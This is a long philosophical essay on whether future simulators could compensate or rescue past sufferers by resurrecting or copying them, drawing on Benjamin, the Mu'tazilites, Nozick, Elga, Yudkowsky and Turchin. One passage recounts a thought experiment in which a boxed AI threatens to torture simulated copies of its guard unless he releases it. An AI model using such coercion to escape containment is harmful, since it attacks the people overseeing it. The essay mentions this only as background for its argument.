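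The author could answer that the test requires recognition, not an exact match, and that people recognise themselves in old diaries despite having forgotten most of what is in them. But the dead person cannot take the test, so the simulators would have to predict her verdict using their own model of her, and the accuracy of that model is what they are trying to check.

It is also unclear what the copies would remember. Simulators could use the DNA of the woman of 1850 to create a child and raise her in a comfortable home, without anyone being burned. But she would never have written the two letters. She would be something like the victim's identical twin, and her good life would do nothing for the woman who died. If the copy instead wakes up remembering 1850, those memories need a source, which in Cannell's design is a re-run.

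Compensating past sufferers requires a stricter standard of identity than Cannell's own argument does. He can say that a recreated grandfather who only somewhat matches the historical one is better than none. But compensation must go to the person who suffered, just as a debt owed to one twin is not settled by paying the other, however alike they are.

The author also doubts the idea because personal identity may not pick out anything real, recreated people might be less happy than other minds a future civilization could make, and preventing human extinction seems overwhelmingly more important. If the living really owe the dead something, the fact that the resources would do more good elsewhere doesn't fully settle the matter, because people have to pay their debts even when a charity could make better use of the money. However, it is difficult to show that the living owe the dead such a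 debt.

### Horkheimer, Benjamin and the slain

In 1937 the philosopher Walter Benjamin sent Max Horkheimer, director of the Institute for Social Research, an essay that described the work of the past as unfinished. Horkheimer replied in March that past injustice is over and "the slain are really slain." Anyone who took the idea of an unfinished past entirely seriously, he wrote, would have to believe in a Last Judgment. He allowed that happiness and suffering might differ here, since joys fade anyway, while death makes unhappiness final. Neocleous shows in *Let the dead bury their dead* that Horkheimer kept to this view in his published essays, writing that even a better society would not compensate for the misery of earlier ages.

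Benjamin answered in his notes for the *Arcades Project*, his unfinished study of nineteenth-century Paris. He held that history is a form of remembrance as well as a science, and that remembrance can complete unfinished happiness and make completed suffering unfinished. He granted that this was theology. Remembering a slave does not benefit the slave, but it can affect what the slave's suffering leads to. In his last theses on history, Benjamin wrote that the working class draws its strength from the image of enslaved ancestors rather than the ideal of liberated grandchildren.

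Christian Lenhardt (1975) named this attitude anamnestic solidarity, from the Greek word for remembrance. He described a liberated humanity as the heir of legions of exploited slaves and workers. The theologian Helmut Peukert (1976) saw a paradox in this inheritance. People in a just society would owe their happiness to victims who never shared in it. It is hard to see how they could be happy while remembering this, but if they forgot it, their solidarity would leave out the people to whom they owe most. Peukert thought only a God who saves the dead could resolve the paradox. Teichert (2009), in *Die Idee anamnetischer Solidarität*, similarly finds that the strong argument from justice rests on religious and metaphysical assumptions. He distinguishes it from a weaker argument that remembrance benefits people close to the victims.

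A working resurrection would do what Peukert relied on God to do. Horkheimer would then be wrong that the dead can never receive compensation, though still right that the injustice happened. Even if the woman of 1850 had a million good years, it would remain true that she burned. But death would no longer make her unhappiness final, because her life would continue and might turn out well on the whole. People could also ask her what she wanted, which would address the philosopher Axel Honneth's doubt that it means much to speak of a communicative relationship with the dead.

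People who can only remember the dead do all they can by remembering them. If they could also give the dead another life, they would need a reason not to. They would not need Teichert's religious assumptions, but they would still have to make the metaphysical assumptions that simulated minds are conscious and that a copy of the victim is the victim.

Neocleous would not welcome bringing back past sufferers. He wants Marxists to redeem the hopes of the dead, and he associates resurrecting the dead themselves with fascism, which enlists them to serve the nation. A person who had really come back could refuse to serve. But simulators have to fill gaps in the historical record, and a regime that chose how to fill them could make the national heroes it brought back agree with it.

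Benjamin warned that "even the dead will not be safe from the enemy" if the enemy wins. He worried about what the victors would do to the memory of the dead. If simulators can re-run past lives, the warning becomes more literally true, because the dead could be harmed again, whereas Horkheimer's slain were beyond further harm.

### The Mu'tazilite doctrine of compensation

The Mu'tazilites, a school of early Muslim theologians, worked out in much more detail what victims should receive. *Suffering in Mu'tazilite Theology* (Heemskerk, 2000) studies one of the most important, 'Abd al-Jabbar, who died in 1024. Many Shiite theologians held a similar doctrine, which *The Compensation Theodicy* (Saeedimehr, 2021) explains. Both schools believed that human reason can recognise injustice without revelation and that God never acts unjustly, so they held that God must compensate creatures for any undeserved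 pain he causes them.

God must compensate sufferers so generously that, given the choice beforehand, they would have accepted both the pain and the compensation without hesitating, rather than have neither. A human wrongdoer owes only the equivalent of the harm, since taking more would be unfair to the wrongdoer. According to WikiShia's *Al-A'wad*, an online encyclopedia entry on the doctrine, God compensates children, the mad and unbelievers as well as the faithful.

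Animals receive compensation too. If God commands believers to slaughter an animal in a ritual, he owes the animal something for its pain. The theologians disagreed about who owes compensation when an animal mauls a person. Some said God does, because he gave the animal its strength and instincts. Others said the animal does, and others said nobody does.

Compensation alone does not make undeserved pain acceptable. The pain must also serve a purpose, which for these theologians meant helping to draw people towards obedience to God. One of their examples of pointless pain is a man whose employer has him carry water from the sea and then take it back, work that would be pointless however well he was paid.

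The philosopher Stephen Maitzen objects that compensating somebody is different from being justified in hurting them. He thinks a blissful afterlife could justify God in allowing pain only if God could not have provided the bliss without the pain. Saeedimehr replies that a sufferer who ends up completely satisfied has not been harmed overall, and that the pain also has a purpose. The first part of this reply does not seem to answer the objection. A rich man who breaks a stranger's leg and then gives him a fortune may leave the stranger better off, but he could have given him the fortune without breaking his leg.

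### How much is enough

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick defines compensation without reference to God. Something fully compensates you for another person's act if it leaves you no worse off than you would have been had they not done it. In economists' terms, he adds, it must leave you on at least as high an indifference curve, meaning that you rank your situation at least as high as the one you would otherwise have had.

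If the prisoner whom the guard shot was thirty and would otherwise have lived to seventy, his afterlife must be worth at least as much to him as the forty years he lost, plus something for the terror of his last hours. Forty pleasant years among strangers might not be enough. He also missed his children's childhood, and he might not regard any length of life without them as a fair exchange.

Nozick says that he "shamelessly" ignores some problems about what would otherwise have happened, such as what to do when the victim's position was about to get worse anyway. Such problems are common in past lives. If the prisoner already had typhus and would have died within a week, the guard took only a week of life from him, although the murder was just as wicked. Some victims have no alternative life to compare with their own. A man born into slavery, whose parents met only because slavers had shipped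 them to the same plantation, would never have existed without the slave trade, so nobody can restore him to the position he would have been in without it.

A resurrected victim could say whether she was satisfied, but her answer might not settle the matter. Turchin's AI gradually improves people's minds to help them cope with the afterlife, and the same powers could make them easy to please. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) similarly advise against creating minds that would probably be miserable, even ones that would endorse their own existence, because their makers might have engineered that endorsement. If the woman of 1850 is to judge by her own standards, she should do so before anyone changes those standards.

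### Who owes it

Normally the person who did the harm should compensate the victim. The guard is dead, but a simulation of all of history would bring him back along with the prisoner. The Shiite theologians held that God transfers benefits from the wrongdoer to the victim, and some of them believed that God lets people commit a cruelty only if they have enough benefits to compensate for it.

Simulators could copy this arrangement by giving the guard a poorer afterlife and the prisoner a richer one. But everything the guard had in the afterlife would come from the simulators, so the compensation would come from them too. And if they used a re-run, they are more responsible for the second shooting than he is, because they kept adjusting the simulation until he fired.

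Perhaps the debt passes to those who gained from the wrong. A future civilization might be rich partly because slaves dug mines and cleared fields without pay. This is a good argument for compensating people whose labour was exploited, but it does not cover a child whose father beat him, since his suffering made nobody richer.

People who inherit such gains can also make payments now. In *Redeeming Our Past*, a talk to the Mormon Transhumanist Association, Youngblood (2019) draws from Benjamin a duty to uncover and repair past injustices that still shape people's lives, and cites Ta-Nehisi Coates's argument for reparations to Black Americans. Descendants can receive reparations without anyone having to live through slavery again. However, these payments do not reach the enslaved ancestors, so they would not settle an ancestor's own claim if somebody could bring that ancestor back.

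People did not cause most of the suffering in history. The post on righting past wrongs lists disease alongside murder, and the Mu'tazilites could do the same. *The Divine and Human Aspects of ‘Ivad as a Deserve*, a study of their doctrine, covers illnesses and disabilities that come from God as well as injustices that people do to each other. If no God is responsible for smallpox, nobody owes its victims compensation. The same is true of the woman of 1850, whose dress caught fire by accident.

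Others might still have good reason to help her, just as doctors treat patients without first asking who made them ill. The theologians disagreed about a similar question. Most thought that God owed sufferers compensation, whereas al-Shaykh al-Mufid thought that God gave it out of kindness. Simulators who help out of kindness may consider who else needs help, so for victims of disease and accident, it is relevant after all that the same computers could make other people happier.

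Bostrom and Shulman suggest a way to include the dead without proving that anyone wronged them. They think all of humanity should have a significant share of the benefits in a good future. Past generations might count as equal members of humanity, since the dead arguably benefit when others carry out their wishes or build fairly accurate replicas of them. Bostrom and Shulman find it very plausible that the dead should get at least some consideration, such as more than 1% of humanity's allocation.

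The two suggestions would give the dead very different amounts. With about 110 billion dead and 8 billion living, equal shares would give the dead 93% of the total. If the dead got just 1%, each living person would have about 1,400 times as much as each dead person. Even 1% might be enough, though. Bostrom and Shulman also propose that everybody should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and giving every dead person that much would take only about a ten-thousandth of the total.

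A civilization that wanted to help the worst off first would have trouble finding them. Letters, portraits and marked graves come disproportionately from people with money, while a slave may appear only as a first name and a price in a ledger. The Forum author expects that recovering some people from the last hundred years would take fairly few resources, and that recovering those who left neither usable DNA nor much writing about themselves would take a great many. Starting with the easiest people to recover would often leave the worst off until last. Simulating everyone at once would not entirely solve this problem, because Turchin would turn some of the people who left almost no trace into background figures, who could not benefit from compensation if they feel nothing.

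### Hurting the victim in order to pay her

If simulators can bring a victim back only through a re-run, they must hurt her again before they can compensate her. Let F be how much worse off the original wrong or misfortune left her, by her own reckoning, let R be how bad the re-run is for her on balance, and let A be the value of the afterlife to her. If she could wake in the afterlife without a re-run, she would be fully compensated once A was at least F. With a re-run, A must be at least F + R, because the simulators have added to the harm for which she must be compensated.

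R might be small, or even negative, for someone whose life was good apart from its last three days, since she also gets to enjoy her good years again. R is largest for people whose lives were almost all pain. This argument was supposed to put them first, but compensating them would hurt them most. A long enough afterlife might still outweigh R, unless, as some philosophers hold, no amount of happiness makes up for agony.

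Even if the compensation is large enough, this way of delivering it is strange. Suppose a court awards damages to a man with terrible burns, but can get the money to him only by burning him again. He might agree if the award were large enough, but the court could not justify burning him without his consent by citing how much it owed him. Creditors can usually forgive debts, and some of the Shiite theologians thought that victims could waive their compensation. But the woman of 1850 can neither accept the terms nor waive the compensation until the re-run is over.

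Nozick asks whether people may infringe another person's rights as long as they compensate that person, or whether such acts should be forbidden. One of his reasons for forbidding some acts is that people would fear them even if they were certain of full compensation. The woman of 1850 can no longer fear a re-run, but a patient in severe pain today would have reason to fear going through the same illness twice if future simulators were free to re-run anyone they compensated.

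The simulators have an excuse that an all-powerful God lacks, because they may be unable to recover the woman without re-running her pain. God could presumably provide paradise without it. *Teodik Bireyciliğe Karşı İvaz Teorisi*, by Aslantatar and Yıldız, compares the Islamic doctrine with theodical individualism, a stricter rule from Western philosophy. Under this rule, God lets people suffer only if the suffering brings them a greater good that could not come about less painfully. A re-run might pass that test if nobody could find a gentler method, but the first fire would fail, since the woman did not need to burn in 1850 to have a happy afterlife.

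But passing the test would show only that the re-run was good for her, not that the simulators owed it to her. Hurting her a second time could be justified only if she would have been willing to go through it for what came afterwards. The people with the worst lives, who have the strongest claims to compensation, are probably the least likely to have been willing.

### Saving AI systems for later compensation

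Minds that already run on computers could avoid this difficulty, because their makers can save them. Bostrom and Shulman think society may owe some AI systems compensation, for instance for restricting them to protect the public. If developers keep copies, they can restrict the systems now and compensate them later, when doing so is safer. For the most advanced current systems, Bostrom and Shulman would store the full state of every running copy when it stops, and they suggest that spending around 0.1% of a system's budget on storage may be reasonable.

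Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has adopted part of this idea. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promises to keep the weights (the numbers that training produces) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) adds that Anthropic hopes to find a way to revive retired models if that would do right by them, though it also says that Anthropic does not know whether Claude's interests matter morally.

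Stored weights preserve a model as it was after training, but not what happened to a particular copy during a particular conversation. Where saving every final state would cost too much, Bostrom and Shulman would keep enough information to reconstruct each one exactly, including the random numbers and the users' keystrokes. Reconstructing a state would mean running the system through the same events again. If the system had suffered the first time, this would re-run its suffering, and the same objection would apply as in the case of the woman of 1850. A copy could be compensated without going through those events again only if somebody had saved its final state.

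## The proposal to rescue past sufferers by copying them

Compensating people after they suffer doesn't change the suffering itself. Turchin's second proposal aims to relieve people at the moment they are suffering, even if that moment was centuries ago. His *Back to the Future* begins with a night when he heard screams from a burning ground-floor flat. Bars on the windows had trapped a young girl, who burned to death. He asks what anyone could do now about pain like hers.

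He answers that a benevolent future AI could make a great many copies of the girl as she would be an instant later, but free of pain. If a copy of a person is that person, the girl should expect to find herself among the copies, and her pain would stop almost at once. He would use the same method against s-risks, possible futures with suffering on an enormous scale, such as one in which an AI with badly chosen goals tortures people. He wants to show that even these futures have a remedy, so people need not give up on AI or on life for fear of them.

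### Not knowing which copy you are

The proposal uses observer-moments, brief stretches of one person's experience that Turchin treats as units. It also relies on indexical uncertainty, which means not knowing which of several identical observers you are. In Turchin's example, an AI makes 100 copies of a man and shuts each one in a box. The boxes look the same from inside, but 99 are red on the outside and one is green. Each copy knows this but not the colour of his own box. Under the self-sampling assumption, he should reason as if he were picked at random from all the copies, so he should be 99% confident that his box is red.

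Bostrom's *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* defends this way of reasoning with a dungeon of 100 prisoners, 90 in blue cells and 10 in red ones. If they all bet on blue, 90 win. If the number of blue cells rises one at a time to 100, each prisoner ends up certain of being in one, and it seems sensible for that confidence to rise gradually. The people in the group can also live at different times. In a case from the philosopher John Leslie, three people receive emeralds in one century and five thousand in a much later one. Someone who has an emerald but doesn't know the century should bet on the later one. This matters to Turchin because the copies he proposes would exist long after the fire.

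Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, defends a narrower principle that covers only people in the same world whose experiences are indistinguishable at the time. In his example, Dr. Evil, safe in his moon base, learns that a group of philosophers has made an exact duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga thinks Dr. Evil should give equal credence to being himself and to being the duplicate, and should therefore surrender.

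To support this principle, Elga imagines experimenters who duplicate a sleeping man called Al and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. After heads they wake only Al, and after tails only the duplicate. Whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, so he should still give heads a 10% chance, which makes him 90% confident that he is the duplicate. Elga shows that this is consistent with the coin's odds only if, in the simpler case where both men wake, each divides his confidence evenly. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objects that principles of this kind usually confuse uncertainty with risk, since having no idea which man you are is different from knowing that the chances are equal.

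Turchin took the idea of rescue by copying partly from Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a half-joking April Fools' essay by Scott Alexander. It borrows a scenario from Stuart Armstrong in which an AI locked in a box tells its guard that it has made a million conscious copies of him and will torture them unless he lets it out. The guard cannot tell whether he is one of the copies. Alexander suggests that a kind superintelligence could likewise simulate a thousand copies of each person at the moment of death, and so move most of that person's consciousness into the simulation.

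### The two versions of the algorithm

Turchin published the first version on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*. Applied to one second of the burns that killed the woman of 1850, it goes like this:

1. The woman is in agony.
2. The AI makes 1,000 copies of her in exactly that state, also in agony.
3. All 1,001 women have the same experience, and none can tell whether she is the original. By self-sampling, each should be 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%, confident that she is in the AI's simulation.
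4. The AI gives each copy a next moment in which the pain fades, followed by a life that gets better and better.
5. The AI merges some of these lives to save computing power.
6. The original woman's next second of burning begins, and the AI repeats the procedure for that second.

The steps follow a logical order and not a calendar. The AI may run thousands of years after the fire, or in another universe.

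Critics objected to the second step, and Turchin revised the algorithm. The AI now makes 1,000 versions of the woman as she might be one second later, with a memory of the burns but little or no pain, so it creates no copies in agony. This assumes that a mind can remember pain it never felt. The original woman then has 1,001 next moments. In 1,000 of them her pain is relieved, and in one she is still burning. If each is equally likely to be hers, her chance of relief is again 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. (The paper misprints this as 0.999%.) Where a cruel AI has caused pain beyond anything human, Turchin would ease it in stages, so that each moment still follows naturally from the one before. For human pain he expects the relief to be instant, with further steps to deal with traumatic memories.

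He also thinks far fewer copies would be enough. If the AI makes one relieved copy of the woman each second, she has a 1 in 2 chance of still being the original after the first second, and a (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, chance after ten seconds.

Another variant copies the moment before the pain starts. A woman whose sleeve is about to catch fire would then have many next moments in which it doesn't. Turchin notes that this helps people who are already suffering less than people who are about to suffer, because by the second day of a burn, each moment follows one that was just as painful.

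### Counting the pain

The first version turns one second of agony into 1,001 seconds. If the AI applied it to every second of the woman's three days, it would turn them into 3,003 days, or more than eight years of burning, nearly all of it felt by copies. In the Forum post, Turchin admits the thousandfold increase and suggests very short pains should count for less, since anyone can bear a tenth of a second of agony. A commenter replied that a tenth of a second of agony is about a tenth as bad as a whole second. Pain may be easier to bear when we expect it to end soon, but an exact copy of the woman would have the same expectations as the original.

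The revised version brings the count back down to one second of agony, the same as if the AI had done nothing. The woman who died in 1850 still feels all 259,200 seconds of her three days of agony. The AI has also created about 259 million happy lives, 1,000 for each second. Burning used to make up all of her next moments and now makes up one in 1,001 of them. A government that halved the rate of a disease by doubling the number of healthy people would not have cured anybody, and the same seems true here. The happy lives may be very good, but on the total view they would be just as good if they belonged to strangers.

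One commenter could make sense of the plan only by assuming that well-being should be averaged across versions of the same person, so that a person's suffering matters less when she has many happier versions. The commenter found this a strange moral theory. It would let a torturer improve matters by making happy copies of the prisoner while continuing the torture.

Even the figure of 1 in 1,024 depends on how one calculates the chance. If the AI copies only the original woman, once a second, after ten seconds there are ten copies and one original. Self-sampling among those eleven gives her a 1 in 11 chance of finding herself still burning. Turchin gets his much smaller figure by multiplying ten even chances, as if each copying halved her chance of still being in the fire, however many copies already existed. Under either calculation, the original woman is still burning at the tenth second.

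A different proposal in Turchin's paper would reduce the total amount of suffering. A future civilization would send a tiny self-copying robot back in time through a wormhole. Its descendants would hide in people's brains and switch off pain when it became unbearable, so the woman would never feel the worst of her burns. But small changes to the past would add up, and Turchin expects that the robots would save the people of a very similar world instead of ours.

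### What the proposal assumes

The copying plan needs at least four assumptions, and it fails in a different way without each of them.

Turchin assumes that everything possible exists somewhere, including every possible mind. If so, the cruel AIs he fears exist, but so do an enormous number of benevolent AIs that can share the work of copying. If only our universe exists, one civilization has to make all the copies itself. It might be able to copy people whose brains were scanned, but not people it knows almost nothing about.

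He also assumes that similarity is enough for identity. On this view, a later moment belongs to the same person if it includes a memory of the earlier one as the moment just before, no matter which brain or computer produces it, so one person can have many next moments. If identity instead requires a continuous physical process, the relieved copies are new people with the woman's memories, and her own next moment is in the burned body. Turchin finds some comfort in that possibility, because a cruel AI that tried to bring us back to torture us would then be torturing someone else.

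The proposal also requires that the number of copies determine what a person should expect. Turchin grants that something other than number may matter. A mind that uses more energy might count for more, since one could imagine slicing it into several thinner minds that run side by side. The AI would then have to find out what matters and supply more of it, which Turchin trusts a superintelligence to do. The first commenter under the Slate Star Codex essay thought this way of talking gave consciousness mystical powers. If a duplicate on the Moon took half of a person's consciousness, that person would have to become less conscious the instant it appeared, and anyone who could detect the change would have a signal faster than light. Turchin could reply that nothing changes in the original except what she should expect, but then no examination of the woman in 1850 would have found any sign of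 her rescue.

Finally, benevolent AIs must have far more computing power than cruel ones. A cruel AI could use the same method to take people from paradise, by making copies of them whose next moment is agony. Turchin expects cruel AIs to be rare, because they would arise from unlikely mistakes, such as a programmer typing a minus sign instead of a plus. He also doubts that they could cooperate, and he takes the fact that most of us are not in agony as evidence that they do not dominate the multiverse. He concedes that a cruel AI that spent a whole universe's resources on one randomly chosen victim might succeed in keeping her. Elga was uneasy about a similar contest, in which Dr. Evil could protect himself in advance by filling his base with hundreds of duplicates who would suffer if they surrendered. The philosophers could then make thousands of their own, and he could make millions. Unless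 the benevolent side had a large advantage, such a contest could create far more agony than it relieved.

### Why the AI has to copy everyone

To create the woman's next moment, the AI needs to know the state of her mind just before it. The AI can't work that out from two letters and an entry in a parish register, and it has no records of victims in other universes. Turchin therefore proposes that it generate minds at random. A quantum device fills a file with random bits, and the AI checks whether the file describes a mind. If it does, the AI gives that mind a painless next moment and a happy future. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible file turns up in some branch, so every possible sufferer gets a next moment somewhere.

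Such a project would also resurrect the dead. Anyone in agony might die in the next instant, and giving a dying person a next moment amounts to bringing her back. An AI that did this for all possible minds would resurrect everyone who has ever lived, along with the dinosaurs and any aliens. Turchin concludes that curing past suffering and resurrecting the dead are a single technology, and that they differ only in the number of copies needed. One copy is enough for someone who has died, because she has no other next moment. Someone still in agony already has a next moment, so the copies must outnumber it. Resurrecting her repeatedly, at one copy per second, would soon produce enough copies.

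The randomness creates a difficulty that Turchin does not resolve. He holds that a copy in a quantum branch counts only in proportion to the probability of that branch, and he uses this rule to explain why the lucky copies that already exist are no help. For every cancer patient, there is some branch in which a doctor is about to tell her that she is cured, but that branch is so improbable that she should not expect to find herself there. The same rule applies to copies made from random files. On the low estimate of 10^11 bits for a mind, a random file describes the woman of 1850 in about one branch in 2^(10^11), and she burns in all the branches that share our past.

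Turchin counts on AIs in other universes to create the people that any one AI misses, as they do for John Smith and John Simpson in his resurrection plan. That works well for two candidates who are about equally common. But random files would mostly describe people who hardly ever exist anywhere, and nearly all of the computing would go to them. The AIs could use historical evidence to choose likelier candidates, but a re-run based on that evidence would bring back much of the pain he is trying to relieve.

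He suggests ways to reduce the work. The AI could ignore any pain that would not lead a rational person to prefer death, such as a night of toothache or, in his view, childbirth. If people can bear even agony for two seconds, the AI could also skip every other second, which would leave 129,600 moments of the woman's burns. In the comments under the Forum post, he worries that AIs might fill the universe with attempts to save every ant that ever lived. He proposes that they limit the resources they devote to the project or let some of them, chosen at random, opt out.

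### Objections on the Effective Altruism Forum

Several commenters were alarmed by the first version. One wrote that something may have gone terribly wrong if the method of preventing s-risks is to simulate huge numbers of people in agony. Another said that AIs that divided the work at random would be hard to distinguish from AIs that tortured people at random. Turchin accepted the point about creating new agony, and the revised version addresses it.

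The plan does not answer the objection that the original still suffers. One commenter called it "an algorithmic trick without ethical value", since the person who experienced the suffering still experienced it. Turchin replied that it is a trick only if identity depends on one particular brain, which the plan assumes it does not, though he did not completely endorse that assumption. But even if he is right about identity and all 1,001 next moments belong to the woman, she is relieved in 1,000 of them and still burning in the other. The commenter replied similarly that identity is irrelevant to the amount of welfare, whether total or average.

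Another commenter said that if they were suffering intensely, it would not comfort them that people who had once been just like them were now very happy. Turchin answered that this reflects a different theory of identity, which is reasonable but has its own drawbacks. Someone else in the thread pointed out that the plan could comfort people in terrible situations only if they believed someone was going to build this AI, and nobody in 1850 did. Turchin concedes in his paper that most sufferers will not know of the plan. He thinks one who did know might reasonably give it a 10 to 50% chance of working, and remarks that many cancer therapies do worse. But a successful cancer therapy reduces the number of people with cancer, whereas copying past sufferers does not reduce the number of people who suffered.

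The commenter who had called the plan a trick also asked what anyone gains from the link to a historical person, since the AI could simply create people with happy lives. Turchin replied that the moment of rescue would itself be extraordinarily happy, as if an angel had told a cancer patient that she was cured. The commenter answered that if this feeling makes for the best life, the AI could give it to someone who merely believes she has just escaped.

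Turchin then argued that cruel AIs would become rarer once they knew that they would lose their victims. But his plan would not deter an AI that wants people to suffer, because every moment of torture would still take place. The deterrent would have to come from his separate suggestion that benevolent AIs simulate cruel ones and punish them. Deterrence would not help the woman of 1850, whose fire was an accident.

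In the same exchange, Turchin said that if nothing connects one observer-moment to the next, creating any happy moments at all dilutes past suffering. That may follow from his premises, but it would leave the AI with no reason to look for the woman.

### Whether copying can change what to expect

The proposal works only if the burning woman is right to expect relief. In the first version, Elga's principle supports this directly, because 1,001 women have the same experience at the same stage and none knows which one she is. In the revised version, the 1,001 women never share an experience, since one second later 1,000 feel relief and one feels the fire. The uncertainty would have to come earlier and be about what happens to her next, which Elga's principle does not settle because it is a rule for working out who you are now. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) considers a person whom somebody scans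 and copies many times, with each copy going on to observe something different, and concludes that our physical theories do not determine what the person should expect.

A further assumption can bridge the gap. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) combines Elga's principle with the idea that, among many identical experimenters, learning which one you are should not change your predictions. It follows that the more duplicates somebody makes of you after a given outcome, the more you should expect that outcome. Turchin needs this conclusion, but it has odd consequences.

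*The Anthropic Trilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2009) gives the best-known example. A person who runs as a computer program buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of the person, wakes them for ten seconds to enjoy the news, and merges them back into one. If it loses, the person wakes up as usual. Weighted by the number of copies, winning counts for 1,000 (a trillion times one billionth) and losing counts for about 1. The person should therefore be 1,000/1,001 confident of waking up a winner, the same as the woman's chance of relief. Turchin acknowledges that his plan is akin to this trick and works only if the trick does.

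Yudkowsky sets out five possible responses and is satisfied with none. One is to accept that the trick works, and that people can steer their own futures by a psychic power that nobody else can detect. Bostrom's *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption* examines a similar power. In one example, Adam and Eve resolve to have a child, which would lead to billions of descendants, unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Adam reasons that he is very unlikely to be one of the first two people out of billions, so a deer will almost certainly come. Bostrom argues that it would be rational for Adam to expect the deer, but that he would almost certainly be wrong. Self-sampling can therefore make it reasonable to expect an event without helping to cause it.

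Bostrom proposed the second response to Yudkowsky, that you should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen, when the copies have merged. Accepting this means giving up the ordinary rule for multiplying probabilities, which Turchin uses to reach 1 in 1,024. It also makes Turchin's recommendation to merge the lives of the rescued risky. If the AI merged the 1,000 relieved women into one, there would be one relieved woman and one burning woman, and the chance of relief would fall from 99.9% to 50%.

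The third response is to deny that it means anything to expect to be yourself in five seconds rather than Britney Spears (Yudkowsky's example). If so, the woman has no personal future that copies could improve.

According to the fourth, extra copies of the same experience add no weight. *A Set-Theoretic Metaphysics for Quantum Mechanics* (2023) reaches a similar result by treating identical copies as sharing a single mind, so the number of copies doesn't affect what one should expect. The 1,000 relieved women would then count as one, and the original would have an even chance of relief. This matters less for Turchin's slower method, which uses only one copy per second. Yudkowsky also points out that a program could give the copies slightly different experiences and let them forget the differences before they merge.

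The last response starts from quantum physics, where branching divides a fixed amount of weight among the branches. If copying a mind worked like that, an AI would gain nothing by making 1,000 relieved copies instead of one. But Yudkowsky could not see what the equivalent rule for computers would be.

The first commenter under his post asked whether somebody who faces torture in an hour should make as many untortured copies of themselves as possible before then, a case very close to Turchin's. Twelve years later, the same commenter knew of no significant progress and had decided that beings who can copy and merge themselves should not use probabilities of this kind to make decisions.

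The trades a person would accept before Yudkowsky's lottery may not show whether he expects to win, because they also depend on how he values his copies' rewards. *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* considers trades in chocolate bars. Its author doesn't let the number of copies inflate what a bar is worth to him, so he refuses to give up one bar now for two after a win, and concludes that he does not expect to win. Somebody who valued each copy's chocolate separately would take the trade.

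In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) argues that bets like these can reveal only what a person cares about. She imagines five copies who are randomly assigned the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, then sleep for a year while being fed in proportion to their numbers. When they wake, and before they notice their own weight, they must all place the same bet on their number. If they care about every copy equally, they should bet on 1, because two of them will win. If they care about copies in proportion to body mass, they should bet on 10. She concludes that the odds reflect only how much they care about each copy, and that reason does not require anyone to weigh the copies equally.

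Her argument concerns copies with identical experiences, as in Turchin's first version, but it seems to apply to the revised one too. If the 99.9% means that each of the woman's 1,001 successors matters equally, then the one in the fire matters as much as any other, and the plan does nothing for her. Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. It recommends thinking of yourself as all your copies at once, which removes the question of which one you are. On that view, the woman would be both the successors who are relieved and the one who is burning.

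No experiment could decide between these views, because they all predict the same observations. If an AI carried out the plan and questioned everyone afterwards, 1,000 women would say that the pain had suddenly stopped, and the original, if she could answer, would say that it had gone on. *Realism about the external world* (2026) makes the general point that people cannot check such probabilities by comparing their observations, although anyone about to go through the procedure would badly want to know them.

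Turchin advises against making an AI carry out the plan before it is superintelligent, has shown that it is benevolent and can judge whether the plan is any good. If his reasoning about expectation is wrong, the first version of the plan will have burned 1,000 more women for every second that the original woman burned. The revised version will have created a great many happy people who remember a fire they were never in, and used computers that could have done something else.

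## Must the pain be felt again?

Turchin's revised copying plan would give people a memory of burning without burning them. If an AI can do that, it could do the same in a resurrection simulation, and the woman of 1850 would not have to go through the fire again. Turchin proposes something like this in *You Only Live Twice*, but he sees a trade-off between how much people suffer in the simulation and how closely the resulting minds match the dead. An exact copy has to live the whole life, pain included. If the AI leaves out a painful stretch, it has to guess how that stretch changed the person, and a wrong guess makes the copy less like the original.

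He also sees a difficulty with his own proposal. To skip the pain, the AI must predict the person's state of mind afterwards. If it can do that without simulating the pain, it can presumably do the same for ordinary days. It could then predict the finished mind without any simulation.

This difficulty is less serious for short episodes. Small errors grow over time, so forecasters can predict the weather fairly well three days ahead but can say almost nothing about a particular day thirty years away. An AI with a detailed model of a woman's mind on Monday might predict roughly how three days of burns would have changed it by Thursday, though it would still need to simulate the decades in which she learned to talk, write and get on with her sister. But suppose a man was born into slavery, went hungry every winter and was regularly beaten. To spare him that pain, the AI would have to predict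 most of his life, and its errors would accumulate. The people who suffered most would therefore have to go through the most pain again or come back least like themselves.

How much such errors matter depends on how accurate the simulation would otherwise have been. A re-run cannot show what happened in 1850, because it is built from the surviving records and general knowledge of how people and burns behave, and feeling the pain adds to neither. With only two letters and a parish entry, the AI is already guessing at nearly all of the woman's mind, so one more guess about her last three days would hardly make the simulation worse. A person whose preserved brain has been scanned does not need to be re-run, because the scan already includes the effects of the pain. The trade-off matters most for people who left detailed records but no scan. Even for them, a diary kept after an illness is better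 evidence of its effects than a simulated illness would be.

### Switching off the pain

Turchin's main remedy is blunting, in which the AI switches off a person's experience when pain passes a set level and approximates the effects on their mind. Turchin would set the threshold at pain most people never feel, such as that of dying in flames, so that blunting would leave most people's identities untouched. The woman of 1850 would be spared the worst pain of the fire but would probably still experience the hungry winters and the difficult birth.

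In a LessWrong exchange from about 2025 over simulations that block pain, Turchin's critic asked why the AI should block only unbearable pain and not also blunt the pain of broken arms and dental work without anaesthetic. Turchin answered that people overestimate how bad moderate pain is, though he allowed that this might vary from person to person. Endometriosis, the critic's example of unbearable pain, affects about one woman in ten. Even if most people never feel such pain, many do, and a threshold low enough to spare them would leave gaps in many lives.

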